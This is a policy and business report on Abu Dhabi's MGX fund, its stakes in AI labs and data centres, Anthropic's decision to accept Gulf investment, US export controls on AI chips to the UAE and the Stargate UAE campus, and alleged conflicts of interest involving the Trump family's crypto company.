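In September 2024 MGX joined Microsoft, BlackRock (the world's largest asset manager) and BlackRock's subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) in a plan to raise $30 billion from investors for data centres and their power supply. They hoped to spend up to $100 billion, including borrowed money. Nvidia and xAI joined later.

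In October 2025, GIP, MGX and the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers from Macquarie for about $40 billion. GIP led the deal, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). Aligned had about 50 sites in North and South America, with more than 5 gigawatts of capacity, some of it still to be built. The price included Aligned's debts, so the buyers did not need $40 billion in cash. They have since completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expansion, according to Varghese. Aligned already has working buildings and paying tenants. MGX's share is not public.

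The French campus is mostly a plan and has yet to supply any computing. MGX announced it in May 2025 with Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. They chose a site near Paris, set its size at 1.4 gigawatts and expected to open the first part in 2028. Varghese reports that MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral now plan a campus of up to 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral.

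### Anthropic's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was slower than its rivals to seek money from Gulf governments. When administrators sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of autocracies in AI.

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. His main reason was that the Middle East had, by his estimate, $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without some of it. He had wanted AI companies to hold back together, but competitors were already taking the money, and he thought Anthropic would only put itself at a disadvantage by refusing. He distinguished selling a purely financial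 stake from building large data centres in the Gulf, which he still opposed because it would put powerful hardware within a government's physical reach.

Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and was "not thrilled about it", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. His more practical worry was that investors could gain influence without any formal rights. A company does not want to annoy a fund that might join its next round, and investors might offer the largest sums only in return for concessions. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without conditions, and refusing if investors later asked for them.

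Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, as Amodei had predicted. The charge is fair, because the company had presented its caution about autocracies as a matter of principle. A better criticism is that planning to resist investors' demands later is a weak plan. A company that accepts money to avoid falling behind will be under the same pressure when the investor asks for something, and by then it will also be used to having the money.

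Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, took part in the $65 billion round in May and bought more shares in the listing.

Anthropic's public positions do not seem to have softened in return. The National notes that Anthropic defended strict controls on chip exports in 2025, when Nvidia and Microsoft opposed them. In January 2026, after the Qatari investment, Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that named undemocratic countries with large data centres as a possible source of AI-enabled tyranny. Abu Dhabi is building one of the largest data-centre campuses in the world, and MGX co-led Anthropic's next round a few weeks after the essay appeared. The timing suggests that MGX did not expect its investment to buy agreement. Private pressure is harder to rule out, because there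 is no record of criticism that a company decides not to make.

### How much leverage MGX has

MGX has very little voting power at Anthropic. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders.

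Ordinary Class A shareholders divide the other 49.9%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) projected that the two companies would own 28.4% between them. Their shares carry no ordinary votes, and neither do those held by Anthropic's charitable fund. That leaves about two-thirds of the shares with a vote. If all of MGX's shares are voting shares, a 1.1% stake gives it about 1.7% of the Class A vote and 0.8% of the total vote. Even a 2.5% stake would give it less than 2% of the total. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share of the vote follows the Class A vote if most of them cannot agree, and disappears once fewer than three remain. MGX's votes could matter slightly more in those cases, but it would still be one of many shareholders.

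MGX has no obvious way to take control of the other labs either. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

No MGX representative is known to sit on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, though EnterpriseAM suggested that board seats would give MGX "unprecedented visibility" into the leading AI companies. Backing all three makes a seat harder to get, because American antitrust law generally forbids one firm from placing directors on the boards of competitors. A foreign investor that gets a board seat or private technical information at an American company with sensitive technology can also face a CFIUS review, however small its stake. Labs therefore have good reason to offer MGX shares without board seats or private technical information.

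Large private investors often get financial reports and forecasts that the public does not see. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the documents filed for Anthropic's IPO. Such agreements usually cover accounts, not model weights or research, and their information rights normally end when the company goes public. Altman has stated in a court filing that OpenAI warned investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made more than passive investments in its competitors. MGX has invested in two of those competitors, so any access it still has to OpenAI's confidential information presumably depends on its staying passive at both.

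The labs' need for more money, which worried Amodei, is the remaining source of leverage. It was probably strongest in 2024 and early 2025, when few investors could put in billions of dollars. By May 2026 Anthropic had plenty of investors to choose from. Anthropic (2026) named six co-leaders for its $65 billion round, and MGX was not among them. According to Semafor, an MGX executive has described the fund's deals as "exquisite opportunities that most people can't access", a description that suggests the companies do not need MGX.

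Going public further reduced Anthropic's dependence on large investors, but the company still needed capital. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion in hand before the listing and about $800 billion of commitments to buy compute. Zinner puts the new money from the listing at about $117 billion. Together these sums cover less than a third of the commitments, so the rest must come from revenue or further fundraising. At the first day's price, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by issuing new shares equal to about 1.1% of the company, and any investor could buy them. OpenAI had not yet listed and still depended on private rounds, so a large investor's refusal would hurt it more.

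Anthropic's suppliers have much more leverage over it than MGX does. Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). Rijo reports that Google can tie that part to revenue targets, and that Broadcom agreed to provide $42 billion of credit that Anthropic can use only to rent chips. Both companies have contracts with conditions and control equipment that Anthropic cannot easily get elsewhere. MGX has no known terms of this kind, and other investors could replace its money.

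Owning data centres could give MGX a stronger position than owning shares, because compute is scarcer than capital. Aligned is poorly suited to this, though, because MGX shares ownership with American partners and tenants sign multi-year leases. Abu Dhabi has more control over a data centre on its own territory, where it supplies the land and the power.

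## The Abu Dhabi AI campus and US export controls

Since 2023, the US government has decided which buyers in Abu Dhabi may have the best American AI chips. It has greatly loosened its terms over that time, while the UAE has moved away from Chinese suppliers and promised large investments in the United States.

### Choosing Microsoft over Huawei

The United States cut China off from leading AI chips in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the UAE. BIS feared diversion, in which a company outside China buys chips and passes them, or access to them, to a Chinese user.

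G42's ties to China gave officials particular reason to worry. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, it had built its infrastructure partly with Huawei and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI. The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that China later used to improve two of its missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. It comes from a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which the *Financial Times* reported on and Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory", and outsiders cannot check it because the assessment is secret. The Biden administration considered adding G42 to the Entity List, which would have restricted its access to American technology, but did not.

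G42 then sided with the United States. It removed its Huawei equipment, and Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over its China fund. The transfer reduced G42's ties to China but did not end the emirate's investments there.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security, export controls and customer identity checks, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Microsoft (2025). Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licences for chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, for use in its own data centres in the UAE. The Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025.

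G42 also got computing power that needed no export licence because it stayed in the United States. In 2023 it began paying the American company Cerebras to build a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, starting in California. G42's researchers could use them from Abu Dhabi and trained the Arabic model Jais on the first one. The relationship complicated Cerebras' plans to go public. CFIUS cleared G42's investment in March 2025, but by that December Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), though G42 was still its biggest customer.

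### Half a million chips a year

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Close allies could buy them freely, while sales to China and other adversaries were barred. The UAE was in the middle tier, where most countries could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over about three years. Companies that met strict security conditions could get more.

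The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before the president arrived in Abu Dhabi. According to the law firm Covington, BIS stopped enforcing the rule but had not legally repealed it by July 2026. The older licence requirement for the UAE remained in force.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) records that the two governments announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt AI campus during the visit. The UAE, which had made its $1.4 trillion investment pledge two months earlier, also agreed to cut AI ties with China and help pay for American data centres. In return, it could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps until 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. Press reports indicated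 that G42 would receive a fifth of these chips and American companies the rest.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips with a 100-megawatt data centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of networking, cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a year's imports of 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, and G42's 100,000 would need about 0.3. Three full years of imports would need 4.3 gigawatts, close to the campus's planned capacity.

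These figures could be half the true values, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two AI processors. If the reported numbers count these modules, each one needs about 5.7 kilowatts, and a year's imports would need nearly 2.9 gigawatts.

The chips arrived much more slowly than the agreement suggested. In October 2025 G42 was arguing that it could own advanced chips safely, after reports that Washington had left it out of the first approvals, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). On 19 November the Commerce Department let it buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security says that the department reportedly held back until it had pressed the UAE on its investment promises, and that only a first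 batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which exports need a licence. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into the more trusted group A:5, which includes close American partners such as Japan and most of NATO. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, appeared in the Federal Register four days later.

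Companies can usually send AI chips to an A:5 country without a licence, but BIS made an exception for the UAE, where they still need one unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. Covington points out that BIS bases part of this exception on the worldwide licence requirement in Biden's diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had promised to rescind.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Expiry |
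|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not stated |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

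BIS gives no reason for treating MGX differently from G42. The most likely reason is that MGX is an investor, while the approved list is for organisations that receive and use chips. MGX may not need approval for much of what it does, because the test concerns the recipient and users of the chips, not a buyer that only pays for them. It could presumably finance chips for Microsoft's data centres in the UAE without a licence. Favourable review would help when MGX backs a project whose operator is not on the list.

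G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and another option is to create a new company based in the United States, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. G42 declined to comment. In a majority sale, Abu Dhabi would give up formal control of its main AI company in order to keep buying chips for it.

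The deadline is a bigger threat to G42 than to the campus. OpenAI and Oracle can keep importing chips for their own use after April, so they could own the hardware while G42 supplied only the buildings and power, a much smaller role than Abu Dhabi wanted for it.

BIS also set a 30-day deadline for decisions on new approvals. The commerce secretary decides in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role.

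### The campus in December 2026

The planned campus covers 10 square miles and will draw on nuclear, solar and gas plants, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

Only the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, has a detailed plan. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, while Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the networking. SoftBank is also a partner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. G42 has negotiated with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over the remaining 4 gigawatts, but had not signed any of them when Semafor published *Abu Dhabi’s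 G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

No part of the campus is publicly known to be working. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, had promised the first 200 megawatts, only 4% of the planned campus, for the third quarter of 2026. By June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as before the end of the year. Epoch AI's page, updated on 23 November, still lists the working capacity as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December and a full gigawatt for January 2028. These figures are estimates, since the page's latest satellite image is a year old, and the first buildings could open or be delayed without much warning.

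### Data centres as targets

Iran attacked data centres in the war that began in February 2026. Its strikes in March damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in an April video that showed the site's location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

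Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project. Stargate UAE would continue with added protection, but the rest of the campus would probably be spread around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the sites makes a single strike less damaging, but training one model across distant buildings is harder than training it in one place.

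An analysis in Just Security estimates how the war affects the finances of a data centre in the UAE. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. On these fairly mild assumptions, the data centre probably earns less than one in the United States. Abu Dhabi's state funds can accept a lower return for political reasons, but its American tenants have less reason to.

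### The argument over security

China hawks in Congress fear that companies will smuggle chips from the UAE to China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when the US and the UAE made their agreement, replied that modern AI servers fill racks about eight feet tall and weighing two tons, so an inspector can count them. He is probably right about a guarded campus with a few known tenants. His argument is weaker for small traders in Dubai, a hub for re-exporting goods, but those traders still need a licence.

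A Chinese company can also rent chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, which counting racks will not reveal. An article in Just Security argues that the July rule made this easier, because earlier limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needs. Covington notes that an exporter still needs a licence if it knows that the chips will train a model for a Chinese military or intelligence user. But a customer can use a shell company to conceal its identity, and the exporter may never learn what the customer trained.

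Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check for such access. But according to the State Department's account of a late March meeting, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system. The July rule does not require it. Remote access is the critics' best argument, and making the monitoring mandatory would address much of it.

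The Just Security article also raises concerns about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Microsoft's agreement with G42 sets security standards, and the State Department says G42's own secure system for American technology is already operating. Weights are at risk in American data centres too, but in Abu Dhabi the host government controls the territory and has capable intelligence services. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its best models elsewhere.

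Amodei's objection to putting powerful hardware within an autocracy's reach would apply even if nobody stole chips or weights. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has answered such concerns by saying American companies will run the data centres. That is true of Stargate UAE, but G42 can also buy chips for itself, and the UAE's armed forces can now buy them without a licence or a stated limit. American operators would notice if the Emirati government tried to take over their site, though they might not be able to stop it. Abu Dhabi's need for a new generation of American chips every few years would deter it from trying.

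Sacks also argued that if America refused to sell them chips, Gulf states would buy from Huawei. This argument was weak in 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. The argument will become stronger if Huawei's production grows.

Supporters of the campus also argue that America lacks the power to run all the chips its companies want. Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) describes how Gulf states advertise their land and energy on this basis. But before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to an estimate in Just Security. The war has probably erased that small advantage. The UAE may still find it easier to supply several gigawatts in one place.

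### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 GB300s. It had spoken of buying 600,000 chips over three years, and it plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centres. The July rule did not ease controls on exports to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences. The United States has announced no comparable chip approval for a Qatari company. An article in Just Security predicts that other Gulf states will ask for the UAE's terms and that the United States would find it awkward to refuse.

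### The Trump family's crypto company

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, helped found in 2024. Its stablecoin, USD1, is a digital token that it promises to exchange for one dollar. In 2025 MGX bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1. The issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return on Binance's tokens would produce $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

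In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family's at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

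The Democrats' report lists ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the chip approvals, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and other senators have demanded hearings. Trump said he had not known about the sale and that his sons handle the business. World Liberty said neither he nor Witkoff took part in the sale. Helberg told Congress that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE had obtained nothing it would otherwise have been refused.

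The record supports the payment in USD1, the overlapping directors and the order of events. Detailed reporting supports the sale of the 49% stake, and World Liberty has not denied it. The claim that the money influenced the chip decisions is an inference. Humain's approval counts against it, since the Saudi company got the same number of chips on the same day without a known stake in World Liberty, though the comparison is imperfect because a Saudi developer pays to use the Trump name on buildings. The UAE's better treatment in July 2026 fits both the allegation and the reason BIS gave, which was the UAE's military and commercial partnership with the United States, including its help in the Iran war.

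A payment of this size to a president's family is a serious conflict of interest even if it changed no decision, because nobody outside the administration can be sure that officials judged the chip exports on their merits. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so they can summon witnesses before G42's approval expires in April.
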